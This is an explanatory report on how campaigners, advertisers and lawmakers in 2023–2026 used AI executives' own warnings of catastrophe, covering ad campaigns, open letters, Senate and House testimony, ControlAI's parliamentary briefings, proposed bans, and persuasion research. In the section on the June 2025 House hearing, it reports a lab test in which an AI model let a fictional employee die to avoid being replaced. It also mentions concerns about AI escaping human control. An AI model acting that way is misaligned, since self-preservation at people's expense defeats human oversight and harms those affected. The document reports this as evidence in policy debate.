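The Future of Life Institute started its Protect What's Human campaign on 9 February 2026 in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (Hardin, 2026) announced a first investment of six or seven figures in each state. The release has no figures for how many people the advertisements would reach.

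In one 60-second film, a narrator says that "our hands built America", and that no machine can feel proud of its work or raise a boy to be good. The film closes with text telling viewers to "regulate AI". In another, which Combs describes in *'Protect what's human'*, the narrator asks whether the next generation will grow up with the friends, teachers and first dates "that shaped us". Neither script mentions extinction or anything an AI executive has said. The campaign's best-known supporter was Megan Garcia, who sued a chatbot company after the suicide of her 14-year-old son.

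The institute had plenty of quotations to draw on, because it keeps its own records of what executives have said about extreme risks. Less than four months earlier, it had also organised the call to prohibit superintelligence. But it designed Protect What's Human for people "already feeling AI's impact", and asked them to support ordinary safety rules. A mother worried about her son's chatbot doesn't need to hear Amodei's odds of catastrophe to want a law, and hearing about a possible future catastrophe might even distract her from it.

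AI money also paid for many advertisements in the US midterm elections of November 2026. Most of it passed through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. The investigative group Bellingcat analysed more than 300 online video campaigns for and against candidates (Koltai, 2026, *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*).

Leading the Future, which opposes rules that would "constrain" innovation, had received $125 million from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders. Its opponent, Public First Action, which wants AI safety rules, had received $40 million from Anthropic.

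Both sides funded separate committees for Democratic and Republican voters, and each committee used the language of its party. Leading the Future funded an advertisement praising a Democrat in Utah who "fought back against MAGA" and another praising a "MAGA warrior" in Texas. Public First Action's committees did much the same in Texas, with advertisements for the Republican Carlos De La Cruz and the Democrat Colin Allred. None of these four advertisements mentions AI. Koltai found that the industry's other election advertising often didn't mention it either, even though polls showed distrust of AI in both parties.

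These films didn't mention AI, so they couldn't quote anyone's odds of an AI catastrophe. They were made to elect or defeat a candidate, and a voter who likes the candidate's stance on Donald Trump may not care about his stance on AI. Public First Action did campaign on AI itself. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*, reported in July that the group would spend $15 million on winning Republicans over to AI safeguards. But the group had taken $40 million from Anthropic, so it was badly placed to run an advertisement accusing Anthropic's chief executive of gambling with everyone's lives.

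No television, billboard or online advertisement in the coverage of these campaigns quotes a chief executive's percentage. One may exist, because Koltai describes only some of the 300 campaigns in detail and a small group can buy online advertising without reporters noticing, but it would have been unusual and much smaller than the campaigns in the table. Anthropic itself used images of doom in a 2026 television advertisement, which showed a burning house and rows of tombstones while a voice asked, "Can AI be trusted?" (Fortune, 2026).

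### Mock terms and conditions

In November 2026 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, released a campaign much closer to the argument from executives' own words. Its website, *Do not accept*, presents the AI race as a contract that the companies have signed on the public's behalf. Visitors read a list of terms, including "You accept that we don't understand how they work", and can add their names to a refusal. The format suits the argument about consent, since most people have clicked "accept" on terms they never read.

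MIRI wrote the terms as if the companies were speaking, which blurs the difference between what executives have said and what MIRI believes. The clearest case is "You accept that this will very likely kill everyone." The evidence MIRI displays beneath it includes the 2023 statement, which Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed. But "very likely" is MIRI's own view, and the statement contains no estimate of how likely extinction is.

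MIRI's section on broken promises is fairer because readers can compare a promise with the company's conduct, which they can't do with a probability. Under the heading "In their words, and what happened", MIRI prints Anthropic's written commitment of September 2023 to pause if its safety measures fell behind its technology, with the date and a link to the document. It then reports that the company dropped the commitment in 2026.

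MIRI planned to show the campaign's film in cinemas and to advertise outdoors in New York. In *rcc's Shortform*, rcc (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong, doubted that the film would persuade anyone new to the subject. The film asserts that superintelligence threatens everything people love without explaining why, rcc wrote, and MIRI doesn't define the term even on the website. Some viewers, rcc added, might confuse it with President Trump's "Super Intelligence" branding. In rcc's view, the film therefore makes people sad about extinction, which they already opposed, without connecting it to the technology MIRI wants stopped. Another user replied that the film seemed fine because plenty of people already distrust AI companies.

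If rcc is right, executives' words could fill a gap in the film. Viewers who don't know why superintelligence might be deadly could at least learn that the people building it have said it might be. MIRI left that for the website, where only viewers curious enough to look would find it.

### The call to prohibit superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute published its superintelligence statement on 22 October 2025. The 30-word text asks for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely, and "strong public buy-in". It doesn't mention extinction, odds or any company. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, gives a list of worries that begins with people losing their jobs and ends with "even the possibility of human extinction".

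This breadth made the coalition possible. The signatories included Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist; Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser; the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore; and Prince Harry. Someone who cared mainly about jobs or human dignity could sign without having an opinion on p(doom).

The executives' warnings appeared alongside the statement, not in it. The Daily Beast's *‘Godfathers of AI’ Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction* reports that the institute included Altman's line about the greatest threat to humanity and Musk's description of AI as "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Neither man had signed, but setting their words beside a list of supporters made it easy to mistake them for participants. This probably explains why The Royal Gazette in Bermuda reported that Altman had made his remark in the letter. The Daily Beast avoided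 that error but left out Altman's "probably" and did not mention that he wrote the line in 2015.

Stuart Russell, who had signed, made the most skilful use of the argument in a comment. He wrote that the proposal was not a ban in the usual sense but only a request for proper precautions, because the developers themselves see "a significant chance" that their technology will cause human extinction. He ended with the question, "Is that too much to ask?"

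Russell's comment puts the burden of proof on the companies. He doesn't have to defend an estimate of his own, and by saying "significant" he avoids choosing among theirs. The word fits Musk's odds of annihilation but is less exact for the other executives' vaguer warnings. Russell also makes the proposal sound milder than it is. Nobody yet knows how to meet the safety condition, so in practice the proposal would stop the work until someone worked out how.

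The institute released a poll of Americans with the statement, and its president, Max Tegmark, summarised the poll by saying that 95% of them "don't want a race to superintelligence". He appears to have based this on the finding that only 5% supported the existing, unregulated pace of development, but people can dislike the lack of regulation and still want their country to develop superintelligence first. The finding that best matches the statement is that 64% thought superintelligence should wait until scientists agree it is safe.

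The July 2026 letter in which AI company employees asked Washington to slow development had more than 1,200 signatures by 29 July, according to MediaPost's *AI Innovators Call For Slowdown, Could Stifle Ad Industry* (2026). The letter is more useful to campaigners than the 2023 statement because its signatories asked for slower development as well as warning of the danger.

### The statement against Anthropic

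The Center for AI Safety had collected Amodei's signature in 2023. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, it published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a three-sentence statement that used Anthropic's warnings against the company. The signatories complain that Anthropic is racing to be first with self-improving AI, despite its own warning that such AI might "escape human control" and concentrate power. They also accuse it of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while weakening its safety pledges, and conclude that it is "not a safe AI company".

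The Center for AI Safety explains in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it wanted to challenge the gap between Anthropic's branding and its conduct. Constantin (2026) details the center's charges in *‘Not a safe AI company’*. The center alleges that Anthropic warned about recursive self-improvement while presenting it to investors as a core advantage, that in February it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

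The signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel economist Oliver Hart and three winners of the Fields Medal, a top prize in mathematics. The leaders of PauseAI, ControlAI and MIRI signed, but so did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, and Gary Marcus, who had told readers in September not to worry about AI killing everyone. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said that people in the coalition "disagree on almost everything".

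They could sign the same text because it relies on the inconsistency argument, which doesn't require anyone to believe the warning. Marcus can think Anthropic exaggerates the danger, Nate Soares of MIRI can think it understates the danger, and both can object to a company that warns of danger and keeps developing AI. Quoting a percentage would have forced them to take sides on how large the danger is. Verdon can likewise read the phrase "self-serving regulation" as a complaint about too many rules, while ControlAI can read it as a complaint about weak ones.

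The signatories also left out a stronger warning from Anthropic's prospectus, of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". They instead paraphrased a warning about power and control, which suited their charge that Anthropic was trying "to amass power". They didn't say where Anthropic had given that warning, which makes the paraphrase harder to check.

The statement could discourage the candor from executives that some campaigners rely on. Its signatories acknowledge that Anthropic's rivals are in the same race, but single out Anthropic because it presents itself as the safe company. A rival that had never warned anybody couldn't be accused of ignoring its own warnings. If companies conclude that being frank about risk mainly gives their critics material, they may say less in future, and the public and the campaigners would know less about what the companies believe.

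### How much context fits

Amodei's full sentence from 2023, including "might be" and both ends of the range, is 26 words long, which a narrator speaking at 150 words a minute could read in about ten seconds. The 60-second films of Protect What's Human therefore had room for the quotation, its date and a note that he gave no timeframe. Altman's joke about the end of the world is 20 words long, only one more than the text of the billboard about the daughter's homework. The people who made these ads could have quoted an executive in full but chose a different message.

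Viewers of an advertisement have no chance to reread or check a quotation. Someone who hears "25%" during a football match can't look up the conference where Axios asked Amodei for his number, and won't learn that he hated the term p(doom). Website readers could follow a link, so an advertiser has more reason than a website's author to choose a quotation that is hard to misunderstand.

Open letters can be long, but every signatory has to accept every word, so Hendrycks kept the 2023 statement to one sentence. A signatory's own comment needs only that person's approval, which is why Russell's October 2025 claim about extinction appeared in his comment and not in the 30-word statement he signed. Journalists who quote the comments and the statement together can give the impression that Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, who also signed, endorsed the developers' odds.

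Websites have fewer limits than advertisements or open letters, and ControlAI uses them in two different ways. It publishes a long list of quotations with dates and sources, but its campaign page has only the executives' signatures. A reader deciding on that page whether to contact a lawmaker therefore sees much less of what the executives said than someone browsing the list.

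## How were they used in testimony and briefings to lawmakers?

Lawmakers have often heard that the heads of AI companies admit the danger, but they have seldom heard the executives' own odds. Campaigners and politicians mostly repeated the warnings without a number, or cited percentages from surveys and from Hinton. One exception is Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who quoted Amodei's 10% to 25% in full in a footnote to her US Senate testimony.

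| Occasion | Words used | Request at stake |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023, US Senate | Altman's 2015 sentence, read to him | Licences and testing for powerful models |
| July 2023, US Senate | Altman's warning from May, repeated by another witness | Safety tests before release |
| September 2024, US Senate | Amodei's 10% to 25%; Altman's "lights out for all of us" | Transparency, audits, whistleblower protection |
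| June 2025, US House | An OpenAI scientist's bunker; "summoning the demon" | A classified testing programme; an AGI safety bill |
| January 2026, House of Lords | Amodei on "unimaginable power"; Hassabis on pausing | An international moratorium |
| March 2026, draft US bill | Warnings from Musk, Amodei, Hassabis and Altman | A halt to new data centres |
| September 2026, House of Commons | Chief executives' warnings of extinction, in the sponsor's article | A ban on superintelligence |
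| September 2026, US Congress | Company leaders "losing control" | A ban, and a pause until a regulator exists |

### Helen Toner's footnote

Toner appeared before a Senate subcommittee on 17 September 2024, at a hearing for people who had worked inside AI companies. She had joined OpenAI's board in 2021 and left after it dismissed Altman in November 2023 and he returned within days. When the hearing took place, she worked at a policy research centre she had helped to found at Georgetown University.

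In *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (2024), Toner told senators that insiders and the public differ most over artificial general intelligence (AGI), which she defined as AI roughly as smart as a human. She said that people in policy debates often treat AGI as "either a science-fiction pipe dream or a marketing ploy", while scientists and engineers at AI companies pursue it as a serious goal. Some of them thought they could reach it in as little as one to three years.

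She then wrote that many chief executives and respected experts believe that if we build AI smarter than ourselves, it is "possible—even likely" that we will be unable to control it, with disastrous results. A footnote to that sentence contains four quotations. It gives Amodei's range, including the words "might be", followed by Altman's "lights out for all of us". Hinton sees "a better than even chance of surviving it", but puts the chance of a takeover at much more than 1%. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, expects the future to be good for the AIs "regardless" and thinks it would be nice if it were good for humans as well.

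The quotations support "possible" better than "likely". Amodei's highest figure is one in four, and it isn't specifically about losing control of AI. Hinton thinks survival is more likely, and Altman and Sutskever give no odds. But Toner printed the words and linked to their sources, so a senator's aide could discover all this in a few minutes, which someone reading a placard could not.

Toner had good reason to quote other people. A senator who regarded AGI as science fiction could have dismissed her own forecast, and a defender of OpenAI could have attributed it to her quarrel with Altman. Neither reply works against a quotation from Altman himself. Quotations make it harder to answer the charge that the warnings are marketing, since someone selling a product might say the same things. To answer that charge, she needed her years on the board and her contacts among researchers, which let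 her testify that people inside the companies mean what they say.

At the same hearing, Senator Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, suspected executives of being too optimistic about AI out of financial interest, the opposite of exaggerating its dangers as marketing. Hendrix (2024), in *Transcript*, records him saying of their rosy predictions that executives always seem to have "a very significant financial interest in what they're saying". To a listener like Hawley, an executive who warns of disaster is speaking against his own interest.

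In her spoken statement, Toner left out all four quotations she had used as evidence in her written testimony. She said only that many people at these companies believe their technology could, at worst, lead to "literal human extinction".

She wanted developers of high-stakes AI to disclose how they test their systems and what goes wrong with them, and independent auditors to check those disclosures. She also wanted legal protection for employees who report dangers that existing whistleblower law doesn't cover. Her other requests were for research on measuring AI, more technical staff in government and clearer rules on liability. She called these measures "light-touch" and didn't ask for a pause.

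Toner's proposals are easier to justify from the footnote than a pause would be. She told the senators that there is no agreed scientific method for assessing an AI model's risks, and most of her proposals would give the government better information. That information would be worth having whether the chance of catastrophe was 1% or 25%, so she didn't have to defend any of the figures she quoted.

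### Altman and Amodei before the Senate

Toner quoted people who weren't in the room, but Altman was present when the same subcommittee quoted him in May 2023. At that hearing, he proposed licences and testing for the most powerful models. According to the official U.S. Senate transcript, the chairman, Richard Blumenthal, read Altman his own 2015 sentence about the greatest threat to humanity's existence and suggested, "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs." Blumenthal said this was his own biggest nightmare and asked Altman for his.

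The interpretation was wrong, because Altman's blog post was about machines wiping people out. But it let him answer an easier question, about jobs. He expected "far greater jobs on the other side" and advised the senators to think of GPT-4 as "a tool, not a creature".

Gary Marcus, who was testifying beside Altman, told the senators that he didn't think Altman's worst fear was employment, and that Altman "never told us what his worst fear actually is". Blumenthal invited Altman to respond. Altman said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", and added that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong". He still didn't mention extinction, although he signed the statement about it later that month.

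Witnesses can't ignore a question the way they can ignore a placard, but the questioner has to know the source. Blumenthal knew the sentence but not the rest of the post, and another witness had to press the point for him. In Musk's lawsuit, a lawyer got a more useful answer from Russell by asking the narrower question of whether anyone could reliably put a percentage on the risk.

Amodei testified to the subcommittee on 25 July 2023, alongside Russell and Yoshua Bengio. He didn't give his 10% to 25% range until October, so nobody could quote it to him at the hearing. Blumenthal did tell the three witnesses that their written testimony had reinforced people's nightmares, including "potentially even human extinction", according to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024).

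Amodei classed threats to humanity as a long-term risk, the last of his three categories, and spent his opening statement on biological weapons. He thought there was a substantial risk that within two to three years AI could help many more people carry out large-scale biological attacks. According to *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), he asked Congress to make new models pass "a rigorous battery of safety tests" before release, including tests by outsiders, and compared the models to cars and aeroplanes.

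Testifying under oath in July, Bengio told the subcommittee that Altman had said there that the technology "could go terribly wrong". Altman's words to the same subcommittee ten weeks earlier were "quite wrong", so Bengio's version made the warning slightly stronger. The July transcript contains errors, such as "philanthropic" for Anthropic in Amodei's statement, but "terribly" is an unlikely mishearing of "quite".

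Blumenthal said he wanted to use the July hearing to "write real laws". He proposed to the witnesses a duty to report AI incidents, like the one in aviation, and Bengio answered "Absolutely", according to the Office of Sen. Blumenthal's *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO and Academic Leaders*. When Toner testified fourteen months later, Blumenthal and Hawley's plan for licensing and an oversight body was still a draft. By then Blumenthal was using Altman's "self-professed fears" against the industry, complaining that companies were rushing products to market despite them.

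### The House hearing of June 2025

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, testified at a House hearing on competition with China on 25 June 2025, nine months after Toner's testimony. Members didn't ask him about anyone's odds of catastrophe. The transcript, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), includes no percentage for catastrophe, though it has two allusions to frightened AI developers.

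Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, played a clip from *The Matrix* and put up a poster about OpenAI's chief scientist, who had reportedly wanted to "build a bunker before we release AGI". Krishnamoorthi said the country should build safer AI instead of bunkers. He was working on an AGI Safety Act that would require AGI to be aligned with human values and to obey the laws that apply to people. The reported remark is vivid evidence that an insider was afraid, but it doesn't help anyone meet the bill's alignment requirement, because researchers don't yet know how to guarantee that an AI system has human values.

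Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told the committee that the architects of these systems were "purchasing remote bunkers and talking about summoning the demon". The bunker claim appears to exaggerate a report that one scientist wanted a bunker, though Beall may have had other reports in mind. He named nobody, including Musk, who coined the phrase about the demon. He was more careful in his request, which was for a classified programme to test AI systems for loss of control and for use as weapons, so that Congress could make informed choices.

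The questioning worked best when it turned to Anthropic's own experiments, because an executive can't call a result his company has published a guess, as he can with his own p(doom). Krishnamoorthi described a test in which an AI model let a fictional employee die to avoid being replaced, and asked Clark whether that was correct. Clark began to explain that the company tests its models in extreme circumstances. "So the answer is yes," Krishnamoorthi said, and Clark replied, "Correct."

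Representative Ro Khanna then asked whether some high-risk uses of AI should require third-party checks, since federal testing was still voluntary. Clark thought it was "too early" and wanted experts to agree on the tests first. Toner had warned the Senate about this argument nine months earlier, objecting that companies kept building more capable systems in the meantime. Clark was also less supportive of mandatory tests than Amodei, who had called for them in his 2023 testimony while adding that the science of testing was in its infancy. Nobody quoted that testimony to Clark, though it would have suited Khanna's question better than any estimate of the odds of catastrophe because it proposed a policy.

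### ControlAI's private briefings

Outside witnesses usually need an invitation to speak at a hearing and get only a few minutes, whereas ControlAI requests its own meetings with lawmakers. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez reports giving 140 introductory briefings to British politicians and their staff between September 2024 and February 2026. Of these, 126 were with the politicians themselves, who sat in the Commons, the Lords and the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

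ControlAI asked lawmakers to support a short statement. It begins with an accurate summary of the 2023 warning, in which Nobel laureates, AI scientists and the chief executives of leading AI companies called the risk of extinction a global priority. This summary includes no odds. The signatories then declare that superintelligence "would compromise national and global security" and ask the government to keep its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

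More than 100 politicians had signed the text by February 2026, although the first staffers and MPs to see it had predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* puts the total at 125 by 5 May, of whom 93 sat at Westminster.

According to García Martínez, the first ten or so signatories were the hardest to win over. After 40 or 50 had signed, supporters began introducing her to colleagues, and more constituents were writing to their MPs. The later signatures are weak evidence of the effect of the executives' words, since a member might have signed because people he trusted already had.

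One parliamentarian stopped her halfway through an explanation and asked, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" She learned to bring up the next step earlier. ControlAI's request also grew, from binding regulation to a prohibition on superintelligence. Some supporters have called for a prohibition in debates and newspaper articles, but the text that all the supporters signed doesn't mention one. ControlAI now has to take the same care with the politicians' signatures as with the executives', because both groups endorsed a warning before ControlAI settled on its remedy.

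A later version for Germany is less accurate. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* states that the chief executives "have warned that AI poses an extinction risk on par with nuclear war". ControlAI had already overstated the 2023 statement this way on its website, and it now asks legislators to sign a text that repeats the error. The group seems to have adapted the text hastily, since a sentence about protecting Germans is followed by one about what Canada should negotiate.

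The briefings have spread beyond Britain. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, reported in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (2026) that the group had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices by March 2026. He also credits its work with prompting a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament, where he testified along with people from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Life Institute.

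### From a warning to a bill

The House of Lords debated superintelligence twice in January 2026. Lord Fairfax, who secured the first debate, asked ministers to protect humanity from risks "including extinction" and feared they might have only about five years to do it, according to Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament. On 29 January, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath began by thanking ControlAI for its support and asked the government to seek an international moratorium.

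According to Hansard, Hunt cited Amodei on the danger, who had written that week that humanity "is about to be handed almost unimaginable power". For a remedy, he pointed to Hassabis's statement at Davos that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries joined in. "We should take him at his word," Hunt said. Hunt gave no odds. Lord Strasburger gave some, including a range of 5% to 20% for an existential catastrophe, but he took them from surveys and reviews of expert opinion.

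Two other speakers accepted that AI was dangerous but doubted the moratorium. Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, thought a moratorium "highly desirable" but impossible in the short term, because President Trump would stand in the way. Lord Tarassenko, an independent member, thought nobody could enforce one. He preferred an ethics commission and a consultation on whether to compel companies to open their models to government testers.

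More quotations from Amodei wouldn't have answered either of them. To get from an admitted risk to a particular bill, a campaigner has to show that the bill would reduce the risk enough to justify its cost, and that governments could enforce it. An executive's odds are evidence only about the size of the risk. Hassabis's remark goes further because it is about a remedy, but he attached a condition that Parliament can't meet alone.

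Debates of this kind end without a vote. The junior minister Kanishka Narayan had set out the government's position in a written answer in December 2025, saying that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously". Asked in the Lords about AI legislation in July 2026, a minister pointed to a bill meant to make regulation serve economic growth.

The Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a bill of his own in September. Beforehand, he wrote in PoliticsHome that "even the CEOs of AI companies" were among those warning of extinction, and complained that the companies were racing ahead anyway. In the Commons, he argued on national security grounds that nobody knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control and that it would be like "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres".

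ControlAI drafted the bill. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* says it would make developing superintelligent AI a crime, restrict work that leads up to it, and require the government to seek a worldwide ban. The law firm adds that bills from individual MPs very rarely become law. Figueiredo's *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the government refused to back this one but was "exploring" narrower measures on national security.

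Sobel and ControlAI had also proposed a narrower measure, an amendment letting a minister order data centres to shut down in an AI emergency. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* reports support from more than ten MPs. Far more had signed the statement, but ControlAI had spent well over a year collecting those signatures.

In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders cited AI executives in his draft *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), dated 24 March. The bill opens with findings, which would give Congress's reasons for the law, and they cite Musk on "summoning the demon" and Amodei on unimaginable power. Most of the executives' predictions in the findings are about jobs. The only odds of extinction are Hinton's 10% to 20%, although Musk had by then given odds of annihilation and Amodei had given his 25% figure.

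Sanders also quoted Hassabis, Amodei and Altman in favour of a slowdown or regulation. But Hassabis and Amodei had said they would support a slowdown if other countries joined it, and his bill would have stopped construction in the United States regardless of what other countries did. The bill partly addressed this with a ban on exporting AI chips to countries without similar laws. Construction could resume only after Congress had passed laws on product safety and on three matters unrelated to the executives' fears of catastrophe: electricity bills, union jobs and sharing the industry's wealth.

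By September, Sanders was again calling for a pause, and now also for a permanent ban on superintelligence. He supported this by saying that company leaders "acknowledge" that "they are losing control of their extremely dangerous" technology. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes a more cautious admission, that they may not be able to control increasingly powerful models.

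The proposed ban is also broader than Altman's 2015 warning, which was about machines that surpass people. Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence to include AI that can match human abilities across a broad range of tasks. Many people would call that AGI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said on the day of the announcement that the company's new model might already qualify. A senator could therefore accept Altman's warning and still vote against a ban that starts at human level.

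## Does quoting executives persuade people?

Quoting executives probably persuades people a little, judging by experiments on other subjects. People tend to trust a speaker who argues against his own interest, but the effect on their opinions is modest and can fade within a week. Researchers have also tested warnings about AI, but the tests closest to these campaigns don't separate the effect of the warning from the effect of hearing it from a chief executive.

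### Why an admission can be convincing

In a classic 1966 experiment, Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams had people read an argument about how much power courts and prosecutors should have, attributed to either a convicted criminal or a prosecutor. The criminal was unpersuasive when he argued for weaker courts, which would have benefited him, but about as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for stronger ones.

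Psychologists explain this by how listeners infer why a speaker makes a claim. A claim that benefits the speaker is weak evidence, because he has a reason to make it whether or not it is true. When a claim would hurt him, the most likely explanation is that he is making it because it is true. This reasoning is an informal version of Bayes' rule.

Eagly, Wood and Chaiken separately tested two ways a speaker can be biased in a 1978 experiment, which Wood (1978) describes in *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change*. Participants read about a town whose main employer could clean up its waste either quickly, at some financial risk, or slowly, at the risk of ruining a river. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech in favour of the environment. Readers thought him sincere but one-sided if he had a background in environmental causes, and suspected him of saying what the audience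 wanted to hear if he was speaking to environmentalists and people who lived off tourism. He was more persuasive when his background or his audience should have pushed him the other way.

Both suspicions can apply to an AI executive. A founder who has long believed that AI will transform the world may sincerely hold a distorted view of the danger, and one who is raising money may say whatever impresses investors. Campaigners who insist that the executives mean what they say address only the suspicion of insincerity.

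Wood then ran her own experiment on 288 female psychology students. They read an interview with an invented student, Jim H., who disagreed with them about restricting pornography on campus. For those who already knew his views on free speech, his position on pornography either fitted those views or came as a surprise. Readers rated Jim as less biased when his position surprised them, and thought the evidence had influenced him more.

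The readers' opinions changed less clearly, and the overall effect fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Wood reports the effect in the opposite direction in one sentence of her results, but in her discussion she treats the surprising Jim as the more persuasive. Neither Jim differed reliably from a third whose views on free speech the readers didn't know. That comparison matters because a campaigner who doesn't quote Altman will usually state the danger in her own words or quote a scientist. Quoting Altman is worthwhile only if it persuades people better than those alternatives.

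It also matters whose interest the speaker is hurting. In *Individual Versus Group Interest Violation* (Petty, Fleming and colleagues, 2001), 66 students read the opening of an essay about who should get a university scholarship. They trusted the writer more if he recommended a rival over himself. When a minority student recommended the children of alumni over minority students, readers were surprised but didn't trust him any more than usual. The researchers suggest that arguing against one's own group can seem disloyal as well as selfless. In a further experiment, this kind of surprise led people to examine the arguments more closely.

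An AI chief executive who warns of catastrophe may be hurting his industry more than himself, especially if his company is known for caution. If so, Petty's results suggest that listeners will be surprised and will want to hear his reasons, which a leaflet with one quotation can't provide. Listeners who think he is making a personal sacrifice may instead trust him and examine his arguments less, as Priester and Petty found in 1995. They might then accept the warning without understanding it, and have no reply when somebody calls it science fiction.

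### A Republican on "death panels"

The experiment most like the AI campaigns quoted real politicians. *Rumors and Health Care Reform* (Berinsky, 2015) reports a May 2010 online survey of 1,701 American adults about a false rumour that President Obama's health care law would force elderly patients to discuss euthanasia with government officials. One group read nothing. The others read a news story containing either the rumour alone or the rumour with a correction from medical and retirement organisations. Some versions of the corrected story ended with a quotation from a Republican senator or a Democratic congressman dismissing the rumour.

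Of those who read the Republican's words, 58% rejected the rumour, compared with 50% of those who read nothing. But the three corrections didn't differ significantly from one another. Among the 876 people who passed two attention checks, the Republican quotation worked best, for Democrats as well as Republicans. Even in this group, its lead over the Democratic quotation could have been due to chance.

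About a week later, Berinsky questioned 699 of the attentive participants again. Among those who had read the Republican's words, the share rejecting the rumour had dropped by about ten percentage points, and the groups no longer differed significantly.

The senator also had an easier task than an AI executive does. He was denying a claim about a provision he had helped to draft, and anyone could check the text of the law, whereas there is no way to look up whether Amodei's 25% is right.

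Berinsky also asked whether people supported the law. Among attentive readers, support was lowest in the group that read the Democrat's correction, even though the correction was true and favourable to the law. The choice of messenger can therefore affect people's views of the facts and of a policy differently. A campaigner who convinces people that AI is dangerous by quoting Altman can't assume they will also support a pause.

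### What people remember later

People may forget who gave a warning before they forget the warning. *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (Hovland and Weiss, 1951) found that people at first discounted material from sources they distrusted, but came to accept it over time as they stopped connecting it with its source. Later researchers found this "sleeper effect" only under certain conditions, such as when the message was strong.

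If AI warnings work the same way, people who dismiss Altman's words as sales talk might later remember the danger and forget why they dismissed it. But if they forgot who gave the warning, they would also forget that it was an admission, and quoting an unexpected speaker would lose its advantage.

Repetition alone can make a claim more believable. In a second experiment, on 1,000 people in autumn 2010, Berinsky asked some readers to identify who had said certain lines that repeated the rumour. Reading those lines again made people slightly less likely to reject the rumour, although the effect was statistically weak. The usual explanation is that familiar statements are easier to take in, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth.

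A campaign that repeats "25%" often enough may make the number feel true to people who have never considered where it came from. Repetition would also spread a misquotation, even in a correction. Someone who writes that Amodei did *not* give a 25% chance of extinction shows readers the false version again.

### Tests of warnings about AI

WordDisk describes three online experiments, published in 2025, in which the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from harm that AI is already doing. They showed headlines to more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some headlines presented AI as a catastrophic risk, some were about present harms such as discrimination, and others were about benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Participants were more concerned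 about present harms than about catastrophe throughout.

This is good evidence that even a brief warning can raise concern. But the researchers compared topics rather than speakers, so the result doesn't show whether attributing the warning to a chief executive would have raised concern further.

A much longer warning had a bigger effect on a friendlier audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports surveys of 89 people who went to a talk and debate at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment if its development went on unimpeded rose from 50% before the event to 70% after it. The share who thought the risk should be a global priority was already 93% and rose to 96%.

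The attendees chose to come, and there was no comparison group. The difference between newcomers and experts is more informative than the overall rise. Among attendees who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it. Among self-described experts, none raised it and 20% lowered it.

AI experts were similarly hard to persuade in a separate survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Their concern rose slightly after they read material on AI safety, but the change was small enough to be due to chance. If quoting executives works at all, it probably works best on people new to the subject, such as the lawmakers who had never heard of superintelligence before ControlAI briefed them.

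*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports the least encouraging result for the campaigners, though it comes from people who share their worry. Two of the four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to build public pressure for AI safety rules. In October 2025, the study tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans. The messages covered jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person saw four messages at a time, picked the most and least compelling, and did this 15 times.

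Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk did worst overall, ranking last or second-last in most groups, though fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should start with everyday harms and use the resulting pressure to win rules, such as independent audits, that would also reduce the risk of catastrophe.

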